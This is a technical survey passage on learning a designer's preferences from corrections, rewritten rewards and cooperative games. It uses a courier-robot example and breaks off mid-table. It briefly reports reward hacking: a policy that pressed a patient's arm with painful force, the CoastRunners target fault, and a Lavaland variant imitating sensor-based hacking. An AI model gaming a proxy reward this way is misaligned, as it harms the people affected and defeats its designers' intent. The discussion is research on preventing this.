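If the streets are fixed and the agent can choose only the task reward, some preferences may be impossible to learn. For example, if only the street and the lawn are open, with noise and lawn shares of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the two shares add up to 0.5 on either route. Raising both weights by 0.4 then makes both routes better by 0.2, whatever the task reward, so the designer's choices can reveal the difference between the two weights but not their sum.

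If a direction v has the same dot product with every available option, the designer's behavior can't reveal θ* along v. Amin and colleagues use a score called spread to measure how far an environment is from this case. For each direction v of length 1, they calculate every option's dot product with v, subtract the average over all options, and take the square root of the sum of the squared results. The spread is the smallest of these values over all directions. If it is zero, there is at least one direction along which the designer's behavior can't reveal θ*. An environment with d unknown weights needs at least d + 1 options to have a positive spread.

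The street and the lawn alone have a spread of zero. Opening the footpath, with the vector (0, 0), raises it to 0.289.

If the spread is positive, the agent can learn θ* by setting R to −c, where c is its current guess. Every option is then worth zero by that guess, so the agent has no preference. But unless the guess is right, the designer does. If the agent happens to pick the option she likes least, she will object as long as some entry of c is off by more than

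ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

where K is the number of options. Each objection lets the agent cut its candidate set with the ellipsoid algorithm, so about d² log(d/ε) objections are enough. For the courier's three routes, the formula gives 3.46ε. With a tolerance of 0.1, the weights could still be off by 0.35, and the designer would have to object to losses as small as 0.029 before the robot knew them to within 0.1.

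The agent doesn't know which option is worst, so the theorem guarantees only that some way of breaking ties works. If the agent picked at random, it would hit the worst option at least once in every K tries on average, so it would need at most K times as many tasks. That increase is tolerable with three routes, but a large environment has an enormous number of policies. Amin and colleagues point out that the agent can choose from a small, varied subset of them.

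### Acting well without knowing θ*

A robot whose only routes are the street and the lawn doesn't need to know the sum of its designer's weights. It may settle on (−0.2, 0.2), which has the right difference, and choose correctly every day. The error in the sum matters once the city fences off the lawn and opens the footpath. If each step at the door earns 0.6, as on the fenced-lawn day described earlier, the robot takes the street and loses 0.15 of true value.

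Amin and colleagues proved that if any entry of the agent's guess is off by more than ε, there is a task that could expose the error by leading the agent to make a mistake. This task sets R to −c and offers a choice between the zero vector and a single unit of that entry. An agent that can't make a mistake in any possible task has therefore identified θ* to within ε. But when nature chooses the tasks, the agent may never face one that exposes its error.

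Identification also matters to a designer who wants to stop checking the agent. The courier robot in the earlier example could make at most 16 mistakes and had made two, but neither it nor the designer can predict when it will make the next one, so she has to keep watching. An agent that has identified θ* to within ε/2 will never lose more than ε, so she can leave it alone. Identification matters too if she wants to give the learned preferences to a different machine, which may face other tasks.

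If the tasks hardly change and mistakes do little harm, though, identifying her preferences is a poor use of the designer's time, because none of the seven tasks in the binary search delivers a parcel.

### Learning by changing what the person can do

An agent that works alongside a person changes her options by acting. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studied an agent and a person who share a reward that only the person knows. At the start of each episode, the agent commits to a policy. The person sees it and responds with the best policy she can, and the agent learns from her response. If the agent's job is to unlock doors, its policy determines the maze she walks through.

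If the agent can create any environment this way, one episode can be enough to identify the reward. For any true reward, there is an environment in which the person's response fits only that reward, apart from rescaling and adding a constant. The agent would need to know the reward to find this environment, but it can check a guess in a single episode.

If the ideal environment has N states and two actions, the designer's response to it gives the agent only N inequalities. These can narrow the possibilities that far only if she is exactly indifferent between her actions in at least N − 2 states, so the result depends on how she breaks ties. Choosing this environment is like guessing the right prices on the first try in the binary search.

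Kleine Büning and colleagues also gave a practical algorithm. After each episode, the agent picks a reward at random from those that fit everything it has seen and commits to the best policy for that reward. Its average loss per episode goes to zero, provided that any reward that would make the pair perform poorly also gives a wrong prediction of the person's response. This condition can fail when, for example, a robot keeps a garden gate locked because it believes nobody wants to cross the lawn, since it will then see nothing to contradict that belief.

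They tested the approach in a 7-by-7 grid and in random environments with 200 states. In the grid, the person steers a cart and the agent unlocks two of the four doors around the cart at each step. Three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3, lie in places only the person knows. In both settings, the agent's loss fell within a few episodes to well below that of an agent that had seen only the person's response to its first policy. In a second test, the simulated person sometimes chose badly and the agent saw only single runs. More runs under the same policy improved its estimate, but runs under new policies improved it much more. The results are averages over only five repeats of the first test and ten of the second.

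A robot and a person don't always want the same thing, as when a car and a pedestrian meet at a crossing. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the two to have any pair of rewards. Its method, BISIRL, uses two nested loops. The inner loop collects interactions under the learner's current policy and finds the reward that best explains the other party's behaviour. The outer loop adjusts the learner's policy to earn more of the learner's own reward, accounting for how the adjustment changes the interactions the inner loop collects. After K rounds, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√K, so the method approaches a point where small changes don't help, though this may not be the best solution overall.

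The experiments covered a deception game, a *StarCraft* battle, robot navigation around a person and a computer security task. The benchmark was a method that was given both rewards from the start.

| Learner's total reward | Both rewards known | BISIRL | Method that assumes a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 |
| *StarCraft* | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 |
| Navigation | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 |
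| Security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 |

BISIRL came within 5 percent of the benchmark in all four. Kleine Büning and colleagues' method, which assumes a shared reward, did so only in *StarCraft*, where the two sides do share one. Its high score in the deception game isn't a success, because the score comes from playing against the learner's own model of the opponent, and a bad model can be easier to beat. These comparisons measure total reward, so they are evidence that the learner acts well, not that it has identified the other party's reward.

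### How many environments are enough

The binary search needs several tasks because a designer who always picks the best option reveals only which option is better, not by how much. A designer who chooses with some randomness reveals more, because how often they pick each option depends on the size of the difference. In a common model, the log of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the difference in their values divided by a constant λ. If λ is 0.2 and the designer takes the lawn on 73 percent of trips and the street on the rest, the lawn is better by 0.2 × ln(73/27), or about 0.2.

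Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a person's behaviour reveals. In one environment, every reward that fits has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and v can be any function of the state. With 20 states and four actions there are 80 rewards to find, but her behaviour fixes only 60 of them, which leaves 20 free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this freedom as a state-dependent potential, like the potentials in reward shaping.

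A second environment can remove the ambiguity in the reward. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two formulas for it must agree for every state and action. This gives a set of linear equations for the two unknown functions v. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Observing the same preferences under two discount factors can also work.

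*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. For each action a, the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a are placed side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a are the two environments' transition matrices and γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount factors. The resulting blocks are then stacked for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stacked matrix, its number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

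Some environments fail the test no matter how many of them the agent observes. If part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, the designer's behaviour can't reveal how much she likes it. A designer who hates rain delivers parcels in the same way as one who merely dislikes it. Not knowing the difference does no harm if the agent can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore gave a weaker test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the best behaviour in a new one. In a 400-state grid with random wind, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough for the agent to act well under others, although the reward was still not identifiable.

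Knowing which features determine the reward also helps. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the required 799. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the algorithm could recover it exactly.

Learning from two environments requires more information than a comparison with seven tasks suggests. The agent must know the probability of every action in every state, which takes many repeated observations, and how the person randomises. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow this idealised model, though their results hold for a wider class of such models.

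Without that assumption, the choice of environments matters more. Amin and Singh tried to recover the rewards of a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 maze with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They generated 100 mazes and tried to infer the rewards from each one separately. Even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in some square. Their remedy was to choose environments greedily, each time picking the one that would rule out the most candidate reward functions in the worst case. This method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

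Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also chose environments greedily, but for a teacher who already knows the reward. They generated 50 small grid worlds and kept ten aside for testing. Demonstrations in about four grids chosen this way taught a reward that gave perfect behaviour in the ten test grids. The same number of demonstrations, spread at random over about five grids, left clear errors. In a set of grids with lava, the teacher needed about 12 environments when it could only press an emergency stop, compared with five or six when it gave demonstrations.

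## Letting the designer rewrite the reward between rounds

In the 2017 model, the designer corrects the agent's behaviour but never the reward it was given. People who build reinforcement learning systems mostly write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and then edit the reward. Language models now do much of this editing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares several such methods. In one of them, Eureka, a language model writes eight rewards for a task, the system trains an agent on each, and the model then revises the best reward. When the task was to make a robot press a button, the agent trained on the best of the eight rewards succeeded in 89 percent of attempts, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

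Each further round of editing helps less. According to the researchers, this is because most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A policy can also score well but behave badly. One high-scoring policy for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, point out that the agent in such a loop treats each version of the reward as the true one until the next version replaces it. Unlike the agent in the 2017 model, this one doesn't build up knowledge of what the designer wants from round to round.

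### The extended protocol

The two loops can run together. No published paper describes the combination below, but its parts come from Amin and colleagues and from He and Dragan.

1. A task arrives. The designer writes a proxy reward for it, or keeps the last one.
2. The agent interprets the proxy in the light of what it has learned so far, and proposes a policy.
3. The designer accepts the policy if its loss by the true reward, θ* + R, is at most ε.
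4. Otherwise she demonstrates a better policy, rewrites the proxy, or does both.
5. The agent updates its beliefs about θ*, and the designer updates her expectations of the agent. The next round begins.

If the designer always writes exactly R, this is the 2017 model again. Rewriting the reward gives her a second way to respond, which helps when she can see that a route is wrong but couldn't drive a better one herself. However, a rewrite is harder to interpret than a demonstration of something better, because the agent learns only that its proposal was bad and that she hopes the new reward will fix it.

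### Why a rewritten reward is not a task reward

The simplest agent would treat whatever the designer writes as the known task reward R and run the ellipsoid or centre-of-gravity method as before. That breaks the proof. The proof works because the same R appears in both of its inequalities and cancels. Suppose the designer adds a patch p for something she dislikes, so that she writes R + p. The agent now proposes x because (c + R + p) · v ≤ 0, where c is its guess and v is again the difference between her demonstration and x. But the true reward is still θ* + R, so (θ* + R) · v > ε. Subtracting one from the other leaves

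(θ* − p − c) · v > ε

The agent's cuts now preserve θ* − p, the part of the designer's preferences that the patch p leaves out. This remainder changes with every rewrite, so a cut that was right for the old remainder can exclude the new one. If p never changed, the agent would learn the remainder, and the bound would hold as long as the first candidate set included it.

The courier robot example shows how quickly this goes wrong. After two corrections, the robot's guess for the noise and lawn weights was (−0.56, −0.11), close to the true (−0.6, −0.2). The designer then adds a noise penalty of 0.6 to the delivery reward. In the next task the lawn is fenced off, and each step at the door earns 2 because the parcel is urgent. The robot adds the penalty to its guess, which gives a noise weight of −1.16. It values the street at 0.42 and the footpath at 0.5, so it proposes the footpath. Under the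 true weights the street is worth 0.7, so the loss is 0.2. The designer objects and demonstrates the street.

The robot then discards every noise weight below −0.56, including the true one. It has also ruled out the remainder, (0, −0.2), because its first correction eliminated any lawn weight below the noise weight. The robot can therefore no longer learn either the true noise weight or the remainder, even though the designer wrote the right penalty and gave an honest demonstration.

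The agent could have subtracted the penalty if the designer had labelled it as a patch. But a written reward usually gives only one number per state, the sum of the task's value, the patches and any errors.

### Reading a reward as evidence

The agent can instead treat the designer's choice of proxy as evidence about her true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this for a single proxy. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that scores well on her true reward in the training environment, meaning the environment she had in mind. The assumption does not cover how well the proxy works in other environments.

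A reward is a list of weights w on features of behaviour, and w covers the whole true reward, which is θ* + R in the terms of the 2017 model. The designer expects an agent with proxy w̃ to follow a trajectory with features φ with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ), so better trajectories are more likely but not certain. Write φ̃ for the average features that result in the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

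P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β measures her skill. At zero she picks proxies at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. The normalising term Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) over all the proxies she could have written. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w)

where P(w) is what the agent believed beforehand.

An invented example shows why Z matters. The designer imagines a day when only the street and the lawn are open and each step at the door earns 1. She can write one of two proxies. The first sends the robot down the street, and the second sends it across the lawn. She writes the second. Here β is 10.

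| Possible noise and lawn weights | Value of street | Value of lawn | exp(β × lawn value) | Likelihood after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 55 | 0.88 |
| (−0.2, −0.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.12 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.88 |

Without Z, the third row would look about 150 times as likely as the first, only because a designer with those weights likes everything more. Dividing by Z leaves only the comparison between the routes she could have brought about. The first and third rows then tie, as they should, since the lawn scores 0.2 higher in both.

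Z is hard to compute because every term in it requires the agent to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full range of proxies with a random sample. The other sums over possible trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, pretends that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations.

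### Planning for the worst case

If the training environment contained no lava, the weight on lava did not affect behaviour there. The agent therefore learns nothing about that weight from the proxy and keeps its initial belief about lava.

How the agent acts on this uncertainty is a separate choice. If it maximises the expected reward, it plans with the average of all the weights it considers possible. The average for lava is whatever the agent assumed beforehand, perhaps zero, so it may drive straight through it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that this is reasonable from the robot's point of view, since an unknown terrain might as easily be a magic carpet. But designers usually have reason to expect unforeseen things to do more harm than good, even if they can't say which things.

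Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the agent sample several possible sets of weights and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them. The agent can pick the worst set once for the whole trajectory or again at every step. Picking it at every step is more cautious and worked much better in their tests. They suspect this is because it needs only one sampled set that rates lava badly, whereas picking once needs a single set that captures the worst case for every terrain.

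Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Inference can't determine what constant to add to each reward, so the "worst" reward in a sample may just be the one with the lowest constant. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt "totally failed" for this reason. The fix is to choose a behaviour that all the sampled rewards must value equally. That choice also determines what the agent does when it is very unsure. If all the rewards give the starting position a value of zero, an unsure agent tends to stay there. If they agree on the value of the average features from training, it tries to reproduce the mix of terrain from training. The second option did best in the team's tests, probably because the new maps resembled the training maps.

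### The Lavaland experiment

The researchers tested robots in grid worlds with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The robot was supposed to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered any lava, and compared robots that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

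In the first of four versions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, and the proxy's weight on lava was arbitrary. The second imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the last two, the robot received only 50 raw measurements per cell and had no feature for lava. The designer fitted a reward to these measurements in one version and to the output of a terrain classifier in the other, aiming for rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

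Robots that used inverse reward design largely avoided the lava in the first two versions and did about as well with a reward fitted to the raw measurements. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to assign lava to one of the terrains it knew, and on most maps it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target.

No person wrote a reward for this experiment. The proxies in the first two versions were random, and the simulated designer in the other two made a single error, forgetting lava. The method also assumes that a designer's errors are independent. A robot that plans for the worst would also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

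### Combining several rewards

A designer who rewrites her reward leaves a series of proxies behind. If each depends only on her true reward and on the environment she wrote it for, the agent can multiply the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

where Mᵢ is the environment for proxy i. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used this formula to make the designer's work easier. Engineers usually look for one reward that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each environment and left it to the robot to combine them.

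In their first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to keep clear of a table, a vase and a person. Averaged over both studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time than joint design, and the result lost 69.8 percent less reward in new environments. People also found separate design easier. Part of the improvement could have come from treating rewards as evidence, but separate design still did better when the researchers treated the jointly designed reward as evidence too.

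Follow-up studies found that the advantage of separate design depends on how the problem is divided among environments. With five features, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. It did no better than joint design when every environment contained all five, since each part was then as hard as the whole, or when each contained only two, which made both methods easy. It saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. The researchers also showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to produce, which is help that real designers lack.

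### When each rewrite answers the last failure

The product formula suits Ratner's studies because people wrote each reward for its own environment, without seeing how the robot behaved under the others. In the extended protocol, the designer writes the second proxy because the first one failed. The formula no longer holds, both because she edits the old version and because she bases the edit on what the agent just did.

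When the designer edits her previous reward instead of starting over, the agent becomes overconfident. He and Dragan describe a designer who starts with a few environments, finds a new one where her reward fails, adds it to the set and revises the reward to suit them all. After every revision, their agent multiplies in a likelihood for the whole set, assuming that each new proxy is independent of the earlier ones. After three rounds it has counted the first environment three times. That would be right if she rethought her reward from scratch each time. But suppose she only adjusted the last version, and the evidence from the first environment was worth odds of 7.4 to 1, like the first two rows of the table above. The agent would then treat that evidence as worth 403 to 1, even though she had told it nothing new.

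Errors can be worse when the designer edits the reward to correct the agent's behaviour, because the edit may then be the opposite of her real preference. Suppose the robot has become too timid and uses a noise weight of −1. The designer, whose own weight is −0.6, adds a bonus of 0.4 for noise. The robot adds the two, gets −0.6 and behaves perfectly. But if it then infers her preference from the bonus alone, it concludes that she likes noise.

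An example shows the size of this error. On a day when the lawn is fenced and each step at the door earns 1, the bonus alone would send the robot down the street. Suppose again that β is 10, and that the designer can write either a street proxy or a footpath proxy. She would write the street proxy with probability 0.38 if her true noise weight were −0.6, and with probability 0.99 if it were 0.4. If the robot multiplies in the likelihood of the same proxy on five such days, it ends up favouring the weight of 0.4 by more than 120 to 1, although its designer never changed her mind and accepted its route every time.

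The correct likelihood of each rewrite also depends on the earlier proxies and on how the agent was behaving when the designer wrote it. Ratner and colleagues start with a formula that includes the other proxies, then drop them to simplify the calculation. The agent can account for its own behaviour, since it knows how it combined the proxy with its own corrections. It should evaluate the route she actually saw, which here was the footpath. But it also needs a model of how she edits, which is harder to build if she chooses her edits to teach the agent.

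*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found in experiments that the scores people give an agent during training depend on how it currently behaves. Even a flawless designer would produce contradictory rewards if she wrote each one for the learner's current policy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example. The first reward gives the worst action the lowest possible value and every other action the highest. Once the learner has dropped the worst action, the next reward gives the second-worst the lowest value as well. Each reward is right for the policy it was written for, but if the two are read as independent statements, the second-worst action has the highest possible value in one and the lowest in the other.

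Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design on AXRP as a game with two turns, in which the person writes a proxy reward and the robot then acts in a new environment. The designer therefore has no turn in which to rewrite the reward. He agreed that a designer who knew how the robot would interpret her reward might write a different one, but said that changes to the training environment were probably a better way to represent further iteration.

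### Asking questions instead of waiting for failures

The agent can restore much of the missing independence by choosing the question it asks the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent offers the designer a short menu of rewards and asks which is best in the training environment. The agent knows the menu, and the designer's choice depends on the menu and her preferences, not on what the agent did wrong last time, so the product formula applies.

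Their example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she stops there. But no version of her reward penalises overnight flights, so the program buys one the next time. Her final reward only showed that the $7 flight was the best on offer. It would be better to ask her to choose between two rewards that both lead to worse flights, a $6 one overnight and an $8 one by day. She would pick the second, and the program would learn that she'd pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

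To choose a menu of rewards, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from the designer's answer. This is its uncertainty about which reward she will pick, minus the noise in her choice that would remain even if it knew her preferences. Building the menu one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random menus. The agent can also fix most of the reward's weights and ask her to set one or two with a slider.

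In tests with simulated designers, agents that used small random menus made better choices in new environments than agents that used ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. Well-chosen menus improved the choices further. However, the simulated designers' errors exactly matched the kind and rate that the agent assumed, and Mindermann and colleagues did no user studies. Menus also can't reveal a preference about something that never occurs in the training environment.

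In He and Dragan's method, the agent chooses the environment and the designer writes any reward she likes for it. In their test, 14 robotics experts from their own institution tuned a simulated car's reward over four rounds. Choosing environments by how much information they were expected to provide led to fewer collisions and other violations than choosing them at random or because they looked difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars, one of which the simulated car hit. But informative environments tend to be ones where the current reward fails, so the designer is again reacting to a failure, which is when the independence assumption is weakest.

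### When both sides correct the same fault

Rewriting and learning can interfere with each other even when neither the designer nor the agent misreads anything. The following example is invented, and the derivation is not from the literature.

Let p be the designer's patch for noise and q the correction that the agent has learned. The agent acts on their sum, so the remaining error is the gap

g = θ* − p − q

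After a mistake, the designer changes p by a fraction a of the gap and the agent changes q by a fraction b. If they do this at the same time, the next gap is

g − ag − bg = (1 − a − b)g

If both make full corrections, a and b are 1, and the next gap is −g, equally large in the other direction. The table follows the courier robot with a true noise weight of −0.6. The lawn is fenced. Ordinary parcels, which earn 0.6 per step at the door, alternate with urgent ones, which earn 2.

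| Day | Parcel | Patch p | Learned q | Noise weight used | Robot's route | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | Street | 0.15 |
| 2 | Urgent | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Footpath | 0.20 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | Street | 0.15 |
| 4 | Urgent | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Footpath | 0.20 |

The robot makes a mistake every day forever. The earlier limit of 16 mistakes assumed a designer who doesn't edit the reward, so it no longer applies. If only the designer or only the robot had adjusted, the problem would have been solved on the first day.

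Smaller corrections help, because the gap shrinks whenever a + b is between 0 and 2 and grows when a + b is above 2. The gap closes in one round if a + b is 1, for instance if each side corrects half of it. If each side corrects 90 percent, the gap changes sign every round and is still 0.06 after ten rounds. These figures assume that both sides can measure the gap exactly, but a real demonstration gives only an inequality, so corrections would be less precise in practice.

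Taking turns is safer because the second side then responds to whatever gap the first has left. If the first side corrects the whole gap, the other has nothing to do. In practice, the designer leaves the reward alone while the agent learns, or the agent stops learning while she edits.

In some published systems, only one side adjusts. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy fixed and have the agent learn a correction to add to it. A person compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, which need not be good. The method is designed to leave the proxy alone where it already ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise to favour lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. It was tested with simulated preferences on four simulated tasks (pandemic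 rules, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a toy garden), and it matched or beat all the other methods on each. Several of those methods oscillated as they received more preferences because small changes in a learned reward caused large changes in behaviour, which is a different cause from the courier robot's.

The learned correction fits only the proxy it was learned for. If the designer later fixed the same fault in the proxy, the agent would still apply its own correction on top, as on day 2 in the table. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) instead leaves the learned reward model unchanged and adds local patches that lower the reward wherever a reviewer has confirmed a fault.

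Who goes first also matters. If the designer patches the delivery reward before the robot has learned anything, the robot behaves well, she has no reason to object, and q stays at zero. Later she gives it a new job, collecting empty crates from a shop, and writes a new reward without the noise penalty, so the robot takes the street again. If she had demonstrated the footpath instead, the robot could have applied what it learned to the new job.

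The designer should reverse the order when a fault belongs to one task, such as the points for targets in CoastRunners. An agent that learned to distrust targets in general might do badly in a game where hitting them is the aim. The designer can't always tell which kind of fault she has found, but she can remove a patch for a trial run to check whether it is hiding something the agent should know. If the robot goes back to the street, she can show it the footpath, and it can learn from the correction because it has now made the mistake.

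## When designer and agent anticipate each other

The courier robot and its designer kept overcorrecting because neither allowed for the other's changes. Predicting each other would help, but it would also turn the designer's demonstrations into messages that the robot could misread.

### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the exchange as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a discount factor γ, and a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) that gives the probability of the next state after the person takes action a^H and the robot takes action a^R. The reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) depends on a fixed parameter θ. At the start, the first state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person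 sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Here θ covers the designer's whole reward, so it corresponds to θ* + R in the 2017 model.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person doesn't know the robot is watching, as Hadfield-Menell put it on AXRP. Applied naively, it also produces a robot that watches someone fetch coffee and then tries to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, the robot is rewarded only when the person is, so it makes the coffee for her. The person also has a reason to teach the robot, even if the rules don't mention teaching, because the robot's later actions earn her reward.

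### One planner with a hidden state

General algorithms for cooperative games in which each player has private information take doubly exponential time. This game is easier because θ is the only private information. We can imagine a coordinator who sees everything the players see except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the designer a rule that covers every θ she might have, such as "take the lawn if you mind noise more than lawns, and otherwise the street". The designer applies the rule to her own θ and acts. The coordinator knows the rule, so can infer from the designer's action which values of θ are still possible.

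The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning a Markov decision process whose state is partly hidden. The state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of policies in the game, so the best pair needs only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

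The problem is still large, because the coordinator chooses among rules instead of single actions. With three routes and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3^10, or 59,049, rules for the designer at every step.

The solution also assumes that the designer and agent agree on their policies before the designer learns θ. Suppose waiting at the depot could equally well signal that noise matters or that it doesn't. A robot built for one meaning will then fail with a designer who uses the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work and admitted that nobody can program a person to follow a set policy. Hadfield-Menell later told AXRP that cognitive limits are probably among the biggest constraints on what people can deliberately convey about their goals.

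### Why the best performance can be a poor lesson

An example from the 2016 paper shows what the designer gains by teaching. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot works alone and can make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Its best plan is to act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible.

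Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The robot expects an expert, someone who makes whatever she likes best and ignores how her choice affects the robot.

| Her demonstration | Her own reward | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Reward from robot's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

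She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is the better lesson when both 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are below 51, that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot finds out that she teaches this way, its best response to each demonstration stays the same, so neither side can gain by changing its policy.

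The researchers then tested teaching in a grid world. A simulated person steered for the first half of the time, after which the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a particular point on the map. The robot inferred the weights with a standard method that expects better paths to be more likely but not certain. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

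φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect on average from a person with weights θ, and η sets the weight on teaching relative to reward. In one example map, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else. The instructive path visited both good spots.

Across 500 random rewards, instructive demonstrations beat expert ones in the value the robot lost, the error in its inferred reward, and the error in the behaviour predicted from that reward. The F statistics were all above 962, which rules out chance, but they don't measure the size of the advantage. The robot lost least when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. If it assumed a perfect one, many rewards implied the same path, and the demonstrator couldn't show it which reward was hers. No real people took part,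 and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned.

The mistake bounds for the 2017 model apply to this kind of teaching as long as the lesson is better than the agent's own proposal by more than ε. However, a teacher can give only a limited speed-up to an agent that cuts through the centre of gravity, because Grünbaum's theorem also implies that no such cut removes more than 63 percent of the candidates.

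### What several tasks add

The cooperative game has only one task, which leaves the reward ambiguous, as Amin and colleagues noted. This ambiguity does no harm within the game. When only the street and the lawn are open, for example, the designer gains nothing by teaching the sum of her two weights. The sum becomes worth teaching once she expects the footpath to open. If a lesson lowers her reward by 0.1 today and raises it by 0.15 on each day the lawn is fenced, the first such day more than makes up for the loss.

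One way to combine the two models is to make the current task part of the state, so that a series of tasks becomes one large game. The designer then has a reason to teach preferences that the current task doesn't involve. But both players would need to know how likely each future task is, whereas the 2017 bounds hold even when an adversary picks the tasks.

### Teaching in two tasks

The binary-search environment shows how much a teacher could save in principle. In this environment, the designer stays in a state when θ* + R is positive and leaves when it is negative. This time she chooses R herself, and she wants the agent to know θ* to within ε. (This example and the calculations on partial knowledge are not from the literature.)

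She first sets R = −θ* + ε. Staying is then worth ε in every state, so she stays, and the agent learns that no entry of θ* is lower than −R, the true value minus ε. Next she sets R = −θ* − ε. Staying is now worth −ε in every state, so she leaves, and the agent learns that no entry is higher than the true value plus ε. The following example shows both steps for the courier robot, with true weights of −0.6 for noise and −0.2 for lawns and an ε of 0.01.

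| Task | Payment on street | Payment on lawn | Designer's choice | Noise weight | Lawn weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
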